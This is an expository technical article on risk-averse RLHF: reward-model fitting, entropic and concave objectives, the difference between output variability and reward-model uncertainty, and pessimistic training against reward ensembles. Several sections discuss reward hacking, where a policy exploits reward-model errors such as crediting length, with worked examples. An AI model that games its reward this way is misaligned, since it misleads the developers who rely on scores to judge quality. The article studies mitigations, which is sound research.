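# Risk aversion over variable outputs and over an uncertain reward model

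## Reward models, policies and two meanings of risk aversion

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Annotators compare pairs of answers. Developers fit a second model, called a reward model, to these comparisons so that it can give any answer a numerical score, and then train the language model to earn high scores. Even when training runs as intended, a language model with a high average score may occasionally give a terrible answer, and the scores may not reflect which answers are good. Researchers call remedies for both problems "risk-averse", although they use different calculations.

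Both remedies involve a reward model and a policy. The *reward model* takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a number r(x, y). The *policy* is the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution π(y | x) over possible responses to each prompt.

### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

The usual procedure, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues describe it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), starts from a language model that has already had some training on good example answers. Developers sample two responses to the same prompt and ask a human labeller which is better. The label gives an order and no quantity, so getting from labels to scores takes a statistical assumption. The common choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden reward r\*, and that a labeller prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

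P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp(r\*(x, y₁)) / [exp(r\*(x, y₁)) + exp(r\*(x, y₂))] = σ(r\*(x, y₁) − r\*(x, y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. A gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%.

The reward model is often a copy of the language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number. Training minimises the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the response the labeller preferred and y_l is the one they rejected. The loss is small when y_w scores well above y_l. This is logistic regression on reward differences, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading the raw score as an absolute measure of value.

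The warning is needed because the loss depends only on differences between scores. Adding 100 to the score of every response to a prompt changes no predicted preference. Bradley-Terry fitting therefore leaves an unknown constant for each prompt, because labellers compare responses to the same prompt and rarely compare across prompts. *ResponseRank* (2025) restates the classical condition that items share a single constant only if comparisons link them all together. A score of 4 for an answer about tax law and a score of 2 for a poem thus do not establish that the tax answer is better.

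The constant affects comparisons across prompts but not the choice among responses to one prompt. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) pooled responses to many prompts and kept the 30% with the highest scores. It then repeated the selection after subtracting the average score of some reference responses to the same prompt from each score, which preserves every ranking within a prompt. On a set of human helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4, the subtraction lowered the average rating of the kept responses by 0.07 to 0.33 points for all six reward models in the main test. The constants those models learned therefore carried some information about quality, even though the Bradley-Terry loss does not determine them.

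### Training the policy

With the reward model in hand, developers train the policy to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the expectation runs over prompts from a training set and responses that the policy generates. The *reference policy* π_ref is the language model before reward training. The KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from it: for each prompt, it is the average of log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] over the policy's own responses. The KL weight β sets the price of moving. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for charging it. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of response on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

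This objective has an exact optimum:

π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The policy π\* multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(reward/β), then divides by Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to 1. The objective for a single prompt can be rewritten as β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π\*). The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π = π\*, so π\* is the best policy.

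Suppose the reference policy gives an ordinary answer with reward 0 90% of the time and a better answer with reward 2 the other 10%. The optimal policy gives the better answer 45% of the time when β = 1 and 86% of the time when β = 0.5. For a real language model, Z(x) is a sum over every possible text, which is too many to add up, so developers use reinforcement learning to approach the optimum. The formula therefore describes the target of training more than its result.

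The unknown constants don't affect the optimal policy here. Adding a constant to all the rewards for one prompt multiplies every term and Z(x) by the same factor, so it cancels. Rafailov and colleagues state as a lemma that two reward functions give the same optimal policy if they differ only by a function of the prompt.

### Concave functions and the price of a gamble

A function is *concave* if its slope falls as its argument rises. For example, the square root rises by 1 between 0 and 1, but by only about 0.05 between 100 and 101. In decision theory, a concave function of the payoff represents risk aversion, because a loss from any starting point lowers the function's value by more than an equal gain raises it.

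A gamble that pays 1 or 9 with equal probability has an average payoff of 5. If utility is the square root of the payoff, the two outcomes have utilities of 1 and 3, which average 2. A certain payment of 4 also has a utility of 2, so the gamble's *certainty equivalent* is 4, one less than its average payoff. More generally, E[u(X)] ≤ u(E[X]) for any concave function u and random payoff X (*Jensen's inequality*). If u is also increasing, the certainty equivalent, u⁻¹(E[u(X)]), never exceeds the average payoff.

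Among these functions, the exponential u(r) = −exp(−λr) has the certainty equivalent −(1/λ) log E[exp(−λr)], called the *entropic value*, where λ > 0 sets the degree of risk aversion. At λ = 1, the same gamble is worth only 1.69. O'Donoghue (2018), in *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds*, notes that the exponential family, with the plain average as its limiting case, is the only one for which the certainty equivalent of a sum of independent gambles equals the sum of their certainty equivalents.

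Bradley-Terry fitting leaves an additive constant in the reward undetermined for each prompt. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) points out that any non-linear function of the reward is sensitive to these constants. For example, if two responses to a prompt have rewards 0 and 1, the concave function −exp(−r) shrinks the gap between them from 1 to 0.63, and training with β = 1 multiplies the odds of the better response over the worse by 1.9. Adding 3 to both rewards fits the comparison data equally well, but the transformed gap is then 0.03 and the factor 1.03, so training hardly separates the two responses. With the untransformed reward, the factor is 2.7 in both cases. Using a concave function therefore requires first choosing a zero point for each prompt. Wang and colleagues do this by subtracting the score of a reference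 response before applying their function, a log-sigmoid.

### Two questions about a low score

Suppose a developer samples many responses to a prompt and one of them has a low score. She may ask how often the policy will produce something that bad. She may also ask whether the score of any single response, high or low, is right.

*Output variability* is the spread of rewards across the responses that a policy may produce, with the reward function taken as known. *Reward-model uncertainty* is the spread of plausible rewards for one fixed response. Statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty *aleatoric*, because it comes from the randomness of a process, and the second *epistemic*, because it comes from having limited data about the process. More data reduces only epistemic uncertainty. O'Donoghue gives the example of a biased coin. After enough flips, an observer knows the probability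 of heads almost exactly, but the next flip is as random as ever.

Caution about purely aleatoric risk can make sense even with complete knowledge. In *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Clements, Van Delft and colleagues (2020) built a small grid world in which an agent walks to a goal beside a cliff. The route along the ledge is short, but on the ledge a gust of wind knocks the agent off with probability 5%, and further exploration would not reduce that risk. The ledge route earns 4.8 points on average, while a longer route away from the edge always earns 4. An agent that maximises the average takes the ledge, but the agents penalised for aleatoric spread learned to take the longer route.

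The wind is part of the environment, but when a language model generates text, nearly all the randomness for a given prompt comes from the policy's own sampling. *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) makes this explicit in its formal model, where adding a chosen word to the text has only one possible outcome. Changing the policy can narrow the spread of its outputs, but collecting more human comparisons will not.

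Banerjee and Gopalan (2024) demonstrate reward-model uncertainty in *Towards Reliable Alignment*. They trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings and had each score the same answer to the question of who created Superman. The scores varied widely. Banerjee and Gopalan attribute this to scarce comparison data and to randomness in training, which stops after one or two passes over the data. Because the answer was fixed, the variation in scores does not come from variation in the policy's outputs.

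Clements and colleagues prove that, with suitable definitions, the total variance of an outcome is the sum of an epistemic and an aleatoric part. A developer who measures only the total therefore cannot determine how much comes from each part.

Economists also distinguish the two attitudes. They call a dislike of spread when the odds are known *risk aversion*, and a dislike of not knowing the odds *ambiguity aversion*. In a choice that Daniel Ellsberg popularised in 1961, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on the urn with the known mixture, whichever colour they bet on. A decision-maker can have either attitude without the other. Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, observes that the standard worst-case method, which picks the policy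 with the best average under the least favourable plausible model, is averse to epistemic uncertainty but neutral towards aleatoric uncertainty.

### Reward hacking and rare harmful outputs

*Reward hacking* is when a policy exploits a reward model's errors to get a higher score without improving in true quality. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) defines it similarly, as high scores with no improvement on the tasks that matter. For example, if labellers tend to prefer longer answers because they contain more information, a reward model fitted to their choices may give credit for length itself, and a policy can then earn a higher score by padding its answers.

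Banerjee and Gopalan reduce the problem to three options, of which the worst has the highest estimated reward. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose three responses have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and the reward model scores the worst one at 3 but gets the other two right. A reference policy that picks all three equally often has an average score of 2 and an average true reward of 1. After training with β = 1, the policy picks the worst response 67% of the time. The average score rises to 2.58, while the average true reward falls to 0.58. With β = 0.5, the true reward falls further, to 0.25. Both trained policies are exact optima of the training objective, so the fall in true reward is entirely due to the one wrong score.

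A *rare harmful output* is a seriously bad response that the policy produces with a small probability. The reward model may score it correctly. Some of the material Chaudhary and colleagues used consisted of the openings of abusive online comments, which a language model had to continue in a civil way. One opening called its target stupid and unthinking. A model with ordinary RLHF training continued with "rancid, hateful, and racist", and the text scored −3.47, near the bottom of the scale. A model they had trained to avoid the worst outcomes turned the same opening into a request to be accountable and fix the matter, which scored +0.49.

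Ordinary training can leave such outputs in place because it maximises average reward. A policy that scores −10 in one case out of 1,000 and 1 in the rest averages 0.989, which beats a policy that always scores 0.9. Chaudhary and colleagues make the same objection to methods that limit average harmfulness, since harmless outputs can offset toxic ones. The KL penalty adds to the difficulty because the exponential factor in the optimal policy shrinks the probability of a bad response but never brings it to zero. If the reference policy gives a harmful answer 1% of the time, and that answer scores 3 below all the others, then at β = 1 the optimal policy still gives it about once in 2,000 replies, or about 500 times a day in a service that answers a million questions daily.

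### One adjective for two remedies

Banerjee and Gopalan call their policies risk-averse, meaning "more cautious of uncertain rewards". They measure how much the scores from their ten reward models vary for each response, and penalize the policy more for raising the probability of responses whose scores vary widely. Chaudhary and colleagues use the term for training that reduces harmful outputs, "particularly rare but significant events". They take an existing reward model as given and train on the average reward of the lowest-scoring outputs in a batch that mixes easy and hostile prompts.

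Both methods can be called risk-averse, since each gives up some expected score to avoid variation in scores. But if the ten reward models disagree equally about every response, Banerjee and Gopalan's penalty becomes the ordinary KL penalty, however widely the rewards of the policy's outputs vary. Chaudhary and colleagues train only on the worst-scoring group of responses, which excludes any bad response with a mistakenly high score.

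## Why the place of the concave function decides which risk it penalises

A developer with several reward models and one concave function has to decide where to apply the function. She can average the models' scores for a response and transform the average, or transform each model's score before averaging. She can also compute each model's average reward for the whole policy and transform those averages. The results differ because averaging removes spread, and the function can penalise only the spread that remains when she applies it.

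An *ensemble* is a group of reward models for the same task. For a fixed prompt, let r_k(y) be the score that model k gives response y, and let μ(y) and σ²(y) be the mean and variance of that response's scores across the ensemble. E_k denotes an average over models, and E_y an average over the policy's responses. The variance σ²(y) measures reward-model uncertainty, but it misses any *shared error*, a mistake that every model makes.

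### Four objectives

Three invented policies separate the possible objectives. Each involves two reward models.

- Policy A always gives the same response, which one model scores 0 and the other 2.
- Policy B gives two responses equally often. Both models score one of them 0 and the other 2.
- Policy C also gives two responses equally often. One model scores them 2 and 0, and the other scores them 0 and 2.

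In every case half of all the scores are 0 and half are 2, so the overall average is 1. The table gives the certainty equivalent of each policy when u(r) = −exp(−λr) and λ = 1. A value of 1 means no penalty.

| Objective | Formula | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility of the mean score | E_y[u(μ(y))] | 1 | 0.57 | 1 |
| Mean utility over models | E_y E_k[u(r_k(y))] | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Entropic value per response | E_y[−(1/λ) log E_k exp(−λ r_k(y))] | 0.57 | 1 | 0.57 |
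| Entropic value of the whole policy | −(1/λ) log E_k exp(−λ E_y[r_k(y)]) | 0.57 | 1 | 1 |

The utility of the mean score penalises only policy B. In A and C, the average over models is 1 for every response, so there is no variation to penalise. Chaudhary and colleagues' training on the worst outputs in a batch is related to this objective because it also treats the reward as known. So is the method in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026), which gives the policy a risk level α along with the prompt so that a user can choose the degree of caution after training.

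Both entropic values penalise policy A but not policy B, whose rewards are the same under both reward models. The two values differ for policy C. The reward for each of its responses depends on the model, but the policy's average reward is 1 under both.

The mean utility penalises all three policies, including policy A, which has no randomness within either model. A common misreading, which goes back at least to Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2019), is that the mean utility is sensitive only to randomness within each model. Their paper, *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, studies agents that hold a probability distribution over models of their environment, and proposes to control the kind of caution by choosing where to apply a utility function. Applying it to the return (the total reward of one run) gives the mean utility. Applying it to the expected return under each model gives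 the entropic value of the whole policy, with −λ in place of their β.

The paper's general formula for the second objective also contains a slip. As printed, it averages over the models inside the utility function, which would leave no model uncertainty to penalise. The paper's formula for the exponential case and its algorithm apply the utility function first and then average over the models, as intended.

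A short expansion shows what happens to the mean utility. For scores that lie close together,

E_k[u(r_k(y))] ≈ u(μ(y)) + ½ u″(μ(y)) σ²(y).

Because a concave function has a negative second derivative u″, disagreement about a response lowers its value even before averaging over responses. Averaging then also penalises variation in μ(y). For the entropic value per response, the corresponding approximation is μ(y) − λσ²(y)/2.

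The experiments by Eriksson and Dimitrakakis show little about which objective works better. In a grid world, their risk-averse and risk-neutral agents behaved almost identically. In an option-pricing task, the agent with λ = 0.001 was overly cautious, while the agents with λ = 0.01 and 0.1 behaved much like an ordinary agent. A higher λ should make an agent more cautious, so something other than the objective probably caused those results.

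Russel, Behzadian and Petrik (2020) found a clearer contrast in *Entropic Risk Constrained Soft-Robust Policy Optimization*. In one task, the agent had to balance a pole on a moving cart whose physics was deterministic but not fully known to it. Penalising the variability in returns due to random transitions left the variance as high as ordinary training did. Constraining the entropic value across models cut the variance by more than half, with nearly the same average return. In an inventory task with both random transitions and an uncertain model, the two methods performed similarly. These are small control problems, but they confirm that penalising the wrong source of variability can have no effect.

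### Splitting the variance

The variance of all the scores divides exactly into a part for each kind of risk. Draw a response y from the policy and, independently, a model k from the ensemble. Write r = r_k(y) and let m = E_y[μ(y)] be the overall average. Then

r − m = [r_k(y) − μ(y)] + [μ(y) − m].

Square both sides and average. For any fixed response, the differences r_k(y) − μ(y) average to zero over the models, so the cross term vanishes and

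Var(r) = Var_y(μ(y)) + E_y[σ²(y)].

The total variance Var(r) is the sum of the mean score's variance across outputs and the average disagreement about a response's score. For small λ, the utility of the mean score penalises the first term, and the entropic value per response penalises the second. The mean exponential utility penalises both at the same rate, since its certainty equivalent is about m − (λ/2)·Var(r).

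That equal rate is a special property of the exponential. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) cites a theorem that, among a broad class of risk measures, only the plain average and the entropic value give the same answer whether they are computed in stages or all at once. A developer could therefore compute an entropic value over the models for each response, then another over the responses with the same λ, and get back to the mean utility. To be more averse to one risk than to the other, she needs two parameters.

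The same total also splits in another way. Let J_k = E_y[r_k(y)] be the policy's average reward according to model k. Then

Var(r) = Var_k(J_k) + E_k[Var_y(r_k(y))].

Here the uncertainty term is the disagreement about the policy's average, and everything else counts as variability. Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023) use this grouping in *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization*. They define epistemic uncertainty through the variance of a policy's expected return across models and count the agent's random choice of actions as aleatoric.

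The two splits can give opposite results. For policy C, which has a total variance of 1, the first split assigns all of the variance to reward-model uncertainty, because each response has σ² = 1, while the second assigns all of it to variability, because J_k = 1 under both models. Anyone who reports "the epistemic part" of a language model's reward variance therefore has to specify whether it concerns single responses or the policy's average.

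### Two worst cases

An entropic value has a second reading as a worst case. For a random reward r with distribution p,

−(1/λ) log E_p[exp(−λr)] = min over q of { E_q[r] + (1/λ) KL(q ‖ p) }.

An imaginary adversary replaces p with another distribution q to make the average reward as low as possible, but incurs a penalty for moving away from p. This penalty shrinks as λ rises. *Dynamic Programming* (2024) uses this identity to connect robust control, a method of planning for errors in a model, with preferences about risk.

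The proof repeats the derivation of the optimal policy with the sign reversed. Let q\* be the distribution proportional to p·exp(−λr). The expression in braces then equals the entropic value plus (1/λ)·KL(q ‖ q\*), so it is smallest when q = q\*. The adversary therefore tilts p towards low rewards, the opposite of how reward training tilts the reference policy.

In policy B, p is the distribution of responses. At λ = 1, the adversary raises the probability of the response that scores zero from 50% to 88%. This lowers the average reward to 0.24, and the penalty for changing p adds 0.33, which gives the 0.57 in the table. In policy A, the adversary instead raises the weight of the reward model that gives the low score from 50% to 88%, and the other numbers are the same.

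Other risk measures penalise the adversary differently. According to *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control* (2025), every convex risk measure is a worst or best case over alternative distributions, with a penalty for distance from the original. The tail average is the mean reward over the worst fraction α of outcomes. For this measure, the adversary may multiply any outcome's probability by up to 1/α without penalty.

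An adversary who reweights outputs can make bad answers more common but cannot correct a mistakenly high score. One who reweights models can only shift weight among the reward functions in the ensemble, so if they all give a worthless answer 10 points, no reweighting lowers its score.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, apply the worst case over models to each response separately. In their example, eight of ten models give a suspect response a high score and two flag it. As λ, the degree of distrust in the reward, grows, the adversary shifts weight to those two. The response's value is the mean of the ten scores at λ = 0 and approaches the minimum as λ goes to infinity. They set λ = 1/β for simplicity, but note that the penalty for departing from the reference policy and the degree of distrust in the reward need not match.

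They also derive a formula with the opposite effect. If a developer treats the true reward as an unknown quantity and averages exp(r/β) over the models before forming the optimal policy, disagreement raises a response's effective reward. With β = 1, a response that three models score 6, 2 and −2 has an effective reward of 4.9, although its mean score is 2. The exponential curves upwards, so averaging on that scale favours responses the models disagree about. A developer who wants a cautious policy therefore has to build caution into the objective, because representing uncertainty about the reward is not enough to produce it.

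The approximation μ − λσ²/2 is exact if the scores are normally distributed, and otherwise is accurate only for small λ. The response with scores 6, 2 and −2 has a variance of 10.7. At λ = 0.1, the exact and approximate entropic values are both 1.47. At λ = 1, the exact value is −0.92 but the approximation gives −3.33, which is below the lowest score any model assigned. Hahami and colleagues point out that no distribution over the ensemble's scores can justify such a value.

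Small ensembles also distort the exact formula. *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization* (Sadana, Delage and Georghiou, 2024) shows that an entropic estimate from a finite sample understates risk on average, because an exponential average depends heavily on extreme cases, which a small sample often misses. In the paper's insurance example, a strongly risk-averse insurer still underestimated the risk with 500 observations, whereas a typical ensemble has only three to ten reward models. Variance estimates from few models are also unreliable, with a relative error of about 71% for an ensemble of five, according to Hahami and colleagues. They still recommend the variance formula as the default because, they argue, a small ensemble estimates the finer features of the distribution even less well.

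### Pessimism about each response or about the whole policy

*Pessimism* means replacing an estimated reward with a lower value where the reward model is uncertain. Pessimism per response is never milder than pessimism about the whole policy. With the minimum as the rule,

E_y[min_k r_k(y)] ≤ min_k E_y[r_k(y)].

On the left side, the adversary can pick the least favourable model separately for each response, while on the right it must use one model for all of them. The extra freedom can only help the adversary, so the left side is never higher than the right. The same argument applies to the entropic values, where the adversary picks a weighting of the models instead of a single model. Policy C is an even mix of two responses that each have a minimum score of 0, so its value is 0 when the minimum is taken for each response. Its average score is 1 under both models, so its value is 1 when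 the minimum is taken over the policy's average.

*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) proves the same result without an ensemble. It treats the reward as a weighted sum of the features in the reward model's last layer, and uses the comparison data to define a region of plausible weights. Its method, AdvPO, trains the policy against the least favourable weights in that region. The resulting penalty is proportional to the length of the policy's average feature vector, measured so that directions the data cover poorly count for more. Penalising each response separately would instead give a penalty proportional to the average length of the responses' feature vectors. The length of the average vector never exceeds this average length, because vectors pointing in different directions partly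 cancel.

*Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2024) arrives at the same inequality but uses the harsher form as an approximation, because the harsher form splits the optimisation into separate, smaller problems. This approximation loosens the guarantee on how far the policy falls short of the best one.

Pessimism about the whole policy is enough for a strong theoretical guarantee. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) choose the policy with the best expected reward under the least favourable plausible reward parameters. If the true reward is linear in known features and the data adequately cover the relevant responses, the policy's shortfall from the optimum shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. They also construct problems in which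 a policy that maximises the best-fitting reward instead has an expected shortfall of at least 0.1 for any n above 1. That policy fails because responses that are rare in the data can have high estimated rewards by chance.

Zhang and colleagues argue that excessive pessimism stops training from finding good policies. They compared AdvPO with a method that penalises each response separately, using the same uncertainty estimate. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers in both orders, and human annotators settled the pairs where its verdicts were inconsistent or tied. On 100 summaries of Reddit posts, AdvPO won 67% and lost 30%. On 200 dialogue prompts, it won 36% and lost 24.5%, with the rest tied.

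These figures don't isolate the effect of milder pessimism, because AdvPO also measures rewards against reference answers, while the per-response method is not described as doing so. The reference answers had a large effect on the summaries, where AdvPO beat a version of itself without them by 74% to 17%. AdvPO's lead over ordinary training also shrank, from 75% to 18% down to 55% to 39%, when ordinary training used reference answers too.

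A developer may also have reason to choose the harsher form, which takes an entropic value per response. Suppose the models disagree about only one response, with variance σ², and the policy gives that response with probability p. The response contributes pσ² to the average disagreement per response but only p²σ² to the variance of the policy's average reward. When λ is small and p = 1%, an entropic value of the whole policy therefore penalises the disagreement a hundred times less than an entropic value per response. If the response might be seriously harmful, the developer may not want the penalty to be multiplied by p twice. Zhang and colleagues' penalty resembles a standard deviation more than a variance, so it avoids the second factor of p, although disagreements about different responses can still cancel.

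Whether good and bad answers should cancel out depends on what the developer is trying to protect. A policy that hedges between two disputed answers, like policy C, has a secure average reward over many users, but half of them still receive a worthless answer, whichever reward model is right.

### A test by ranking

*Best-of-n sampling* can test whether a transformation responds to disagreement between reward models. The policy generates n responses to a prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. If u is strictly increasing, the response with the highest μ(y) also has the highest u(μ(y)), so applying u to a single score never changes which response the developer keeps, however concave u is.

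*Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) and *BOND* (2024) extend this point to methods that train a policy to imitate best-of-n sampling. The training target depends only on how responses rank, so applying any strictly increasing function to the reward leaves it unchanged. *BOND* includes a conjecture that ignoring how far a response outscores the others makes such methods more robust to reward hacking. If so, it would protect against extreme scores, but not against a bad response that the reward model ranks first.

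Pessimism about the reward model can change which response best-of-n selects. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) proposes a version that keeps the response with the highest lower confidence bound on its reward. Suppose three models score one response (1, 1, 1) and another (6, 2, −2). The second has the higher mean, so it wins ordinary best-of-n, and it still wins if the developer applies an increasing concave function to the mean. It loses if she ranks by the minimum. It also loses if she transforms each model's score with −exp(−r) before averaging, because its scores have an entropic value of −0.92, compared with 1 for the other response. Checking whether the winner changes therefore distinguishes applying the concave function to each model's score from applying it to the mean, although the two formulas look nearly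 identical. This test would miss a penalty that is equal for every response, because such a penalty doesn't change the ranking.

Reinforcement learning depends on the gaps between rewards as well as their order, so a function that shrinks a gap changes the optimal policy even when it keeps the rewards in the same order.

### Three answers to one prompt

The following illustration uses invented scores to compare the effects on a trained policy. Three reward models score three possible answers to a prompt:

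- an ordinary answer, which they score (1, 1, 1);
- a bad answer on which they disagree, with scores (6, 2, −2);
- a bad answer on which they share an error, with scores (4, 4, 4).

The reference policy gives these answers 90%, 5% and 5% of the time, and the KL weight β is 1. The concave function is the log-sigmoid that Wang and colleagues use, log σ(r) = −log(1 + exp(−r)), with the zero point at a score of 0. Each row shows the optimal policy for one choice of reward.

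| Reward used in training | Ordinary answer | Disputed bad answer | Bad answer with shared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 44% | 7% | 49% |
| Log-sigmoid of the mean | 88% | 6% | 7% |
| Mean of the log-sigmoids | 90% | 3% | 7% |
| Minimum score | 47% | 0.1% | 53% |
| Log-sigmoid of the minimum | 92% | 0.8% | 7% |

With the mean score, training multiplies the three reference probabilities by e, e² and e⁴ (about 2.7, 7.4 and 55), then rescales them to add to 1. The answer with the shared error rises from 5% to nearly half of all replies.

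Using the minimum instead of the mean lowers only the disputed answer's reward, from 2 to −2, which nearly eliminates that answer. The other two answers take over its share in proportion to their own, so the answer with the shared error becomes slightly more common.

The log-sigmoid of the mean, by contrast, multiplies the reference probabilities by 0.73, 0.88 and 0.98, because exp(log σ(r)) = σ(r). These factors are so close together that the policy barely changes. Both bad answers still become more likely relative to the ordinary one, and their combined share rises from 10% to about 12%.

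Averaging the log-sigmoids over the models lowers the disputed answer's share from 6% to 3%, because one model's score of −2 now lowers the average sharply. Taking the log-sigmoid of the minimum reduces the share further, to 0.8%. This is still higher than the share under the minimum alone, because the log-sigmoid shrinks the gap between the ordinary and disputed answers from 3 to 1.8. In this example, the concave function weakens the pessimism that comes from taking the minimum, while limiting the damage from the shared error.

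The log-sigmoid's advantage here comes mostly from keeping the policy near the reference. The plain mean with β = 10 gives almost the same policy (88%, 5% and 7%). The two differ more when the shared error is larger. If all three models gave the third answer 10 points, that answer would make up over 99% of replies under the mean with β = 1 and 11% with β = 10. Under the log-sigmoid it would stay at 7%, because log σ(r) never rises above 0.

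The example also assumes the "bad" labels, and none of the five objectives uses them. An excellent answer with scores (4, 4, 4) would get the same 7% under the log-sigmoid, and the mean's 49% would then be an improvement. If the model that scored the disputed answer 6 were right, the minimum would have nearly eliminated the best of the three answers.

Finally, the results depend on additive constants that comparison data do not determine. If the zero point were 5 units higher, the mean scores would be −4, −3 and −1, where the log-sigmoid is closer to a straight line. The optimal policy for the log-sigmoid of the mean would then be 51%, 7% and 42%, and would lose most of its protection. The minimum is also sensitive to these constants when they differ between models. If 3 is added to all of the third model's scores, the disputed answer's minimum rises from −2 to 1, level with the ordinary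 answer, and its share of replies rises from 0.1% to 2.6%. Measuring each model's scores against its own score for a reference answer, as Zhang and colleagues do with a single model, cancels these constants.

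## Concave functions of each response's reward, and their effect on reward hacking

A concave function of the reward needs a zero point for each prompt. Its shape also needs a justification, because infinitely many increasing functions are concave. Wang and colleagues derive the zero point and the shape from one definition of a good response.

### Deriving the centred log-sigmoid

Suppose that each response to a prompt x is either good (G = 1) or not. An ideal policy would answer as the reference policy does, but give only good responses. By Bayes' rule, that policy is

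p(y | x, G = 1) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · p(G = 1 | x, y).

It multiplies each response's reference probability by the chance that the response is good. To make the strength of this adjustment variable, Wang and colleagues raise the chance to the power 1/β:

π_target(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · p(G = 1 | x, y)^(1/β).

Training on a reward u with KL weight β has the optimum π_ref(y | x) · exp(u(x, y)/β), up to rescaling. The two policies coincide if

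u(x, y) = log p(G = 1 | x, y).

A reward model predicts comparisons, so it gives no such probability until "good" means winning a comparison. Wang and colleagues call a response good if a labeller would prefer it to a chosen reference response y_ref. Under the Bradley-Terry model this happens with probability σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)), where r_ref(x) is the score of the reference response. The reward for training is therefore

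u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)).

The slope of this function is 1 − σ(r − r_ref), the probability that the reference response would win. It is close to 1 when r is far below r_ref, ½ when the two are equal, and close to 0 when r is far above r_ref.

If one response beats the reference response 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time, their raw rewards are 4.6 and 6.9 above r_ref. With β = 1, training on the raw reward multiplies the odds of the second response over the first by exp(2.3), or about 10, while training on the transformed reward multiplies them by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01. If the reference response is already good, a person would see little difference between the two, and Wang and colleagues doubt that a learned reward model can reliably tell them apart.

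The factor between a response that beats the reference 0.1% of the time and one that beats it 1% of the time is about 10 with either reward, so the log-sigmoid penalizes bad responses no more than the raw reward does. Bad responses have more relative influence under the log-sigmoid only because it reduces the influence of good ones.

The function flattens at the top because it treats "good" as a yes-or-no matter. Once a response is nearly certain to beat the reference, raising its reward further adds almost nothing. A developer who wants the best possible answer, not just one that reliably beats the reference, has no reason to adopt this target.

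### A reference for each prompt

The reference r_ref determines where the function bends. If r_ref is far below the scores of typical responses, those responses all lie on the flat part and training stops improving them too early. If r_ref is far above those scores, the transform has little effect. No single value suits every prompt, because the scores include an unknown constant that differs from prompt to prompt.

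For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used variations on "I can't answer that" as reference responses, since a refusal is harmless enough. A refusal is too easy to beat on helpfulness, so for that they sampled 64 responses to each prompt from the reference policy and aimed for the 85th percentile of the responses' scores. They trained two further models to predict the mean and standard deviation of a prompt's scores, and calculated the percentile from those predictions, assuming the scores were normally distributed.

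On the helpfulness task, subtracting r_ref without applying the log-sigmoid left performance unchanged, as the theory predicts, because subtracting a constant for each prompt doesn't change the optimal policy. Applying the log-sigmoid with r_ref = 0 for every prompt gave worse performance than training on the raw reward.

*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) goes further and builds the transform from the whole distribution of a prompt's reference scores, which it estimates from a sample of completions. In its main comparison, the same raw reward is transformed to a lower value on an easy prompt, where the reference policy already scores well, than on a hard one. Judging difficulty by these scores assumes that raw rewards share a scale across prompts, which comparisons between responses to the same prompt don't establish.

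### The effect on training

Wang and colleagues trained PaLM-2-XXS, a small Google language model, on Anthropic's public comparisons of chatbot replies, about 44,000 for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. They used half of each set to train reward models with 220 million parameters (T5-base) and the other half to train the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard form of reinforcement learning for language models.

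They repeated the training at several KL weights, which matters for a fair test because a flatter reward at a fixed KL weight keeps the policy closer to the reference, as a larger weight would. To reach similar distances from the reference policy on the helpfulness task, they used KL weights of about 0.02 to 0.14 with the transformed reward and 0.09 to 0.29 with the raw one.

Two judges compared the trained policies with the reference policy. One was a larger reward model, T5-XXL, which counted a win only if a response beat the 85th percentile of the reference policy's helpfulness scores or the 95th percentile of its harmlessness scores. The other was a larger PaLM-2 model, which compared each pair of responses in both orders. The transformed reward gave higher win rates under both judges at every KL distance. Unlike the PaLM-2 judge, T5-XXL learned from the same human comparisons as the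 training reward models, so it may share some of their errors.

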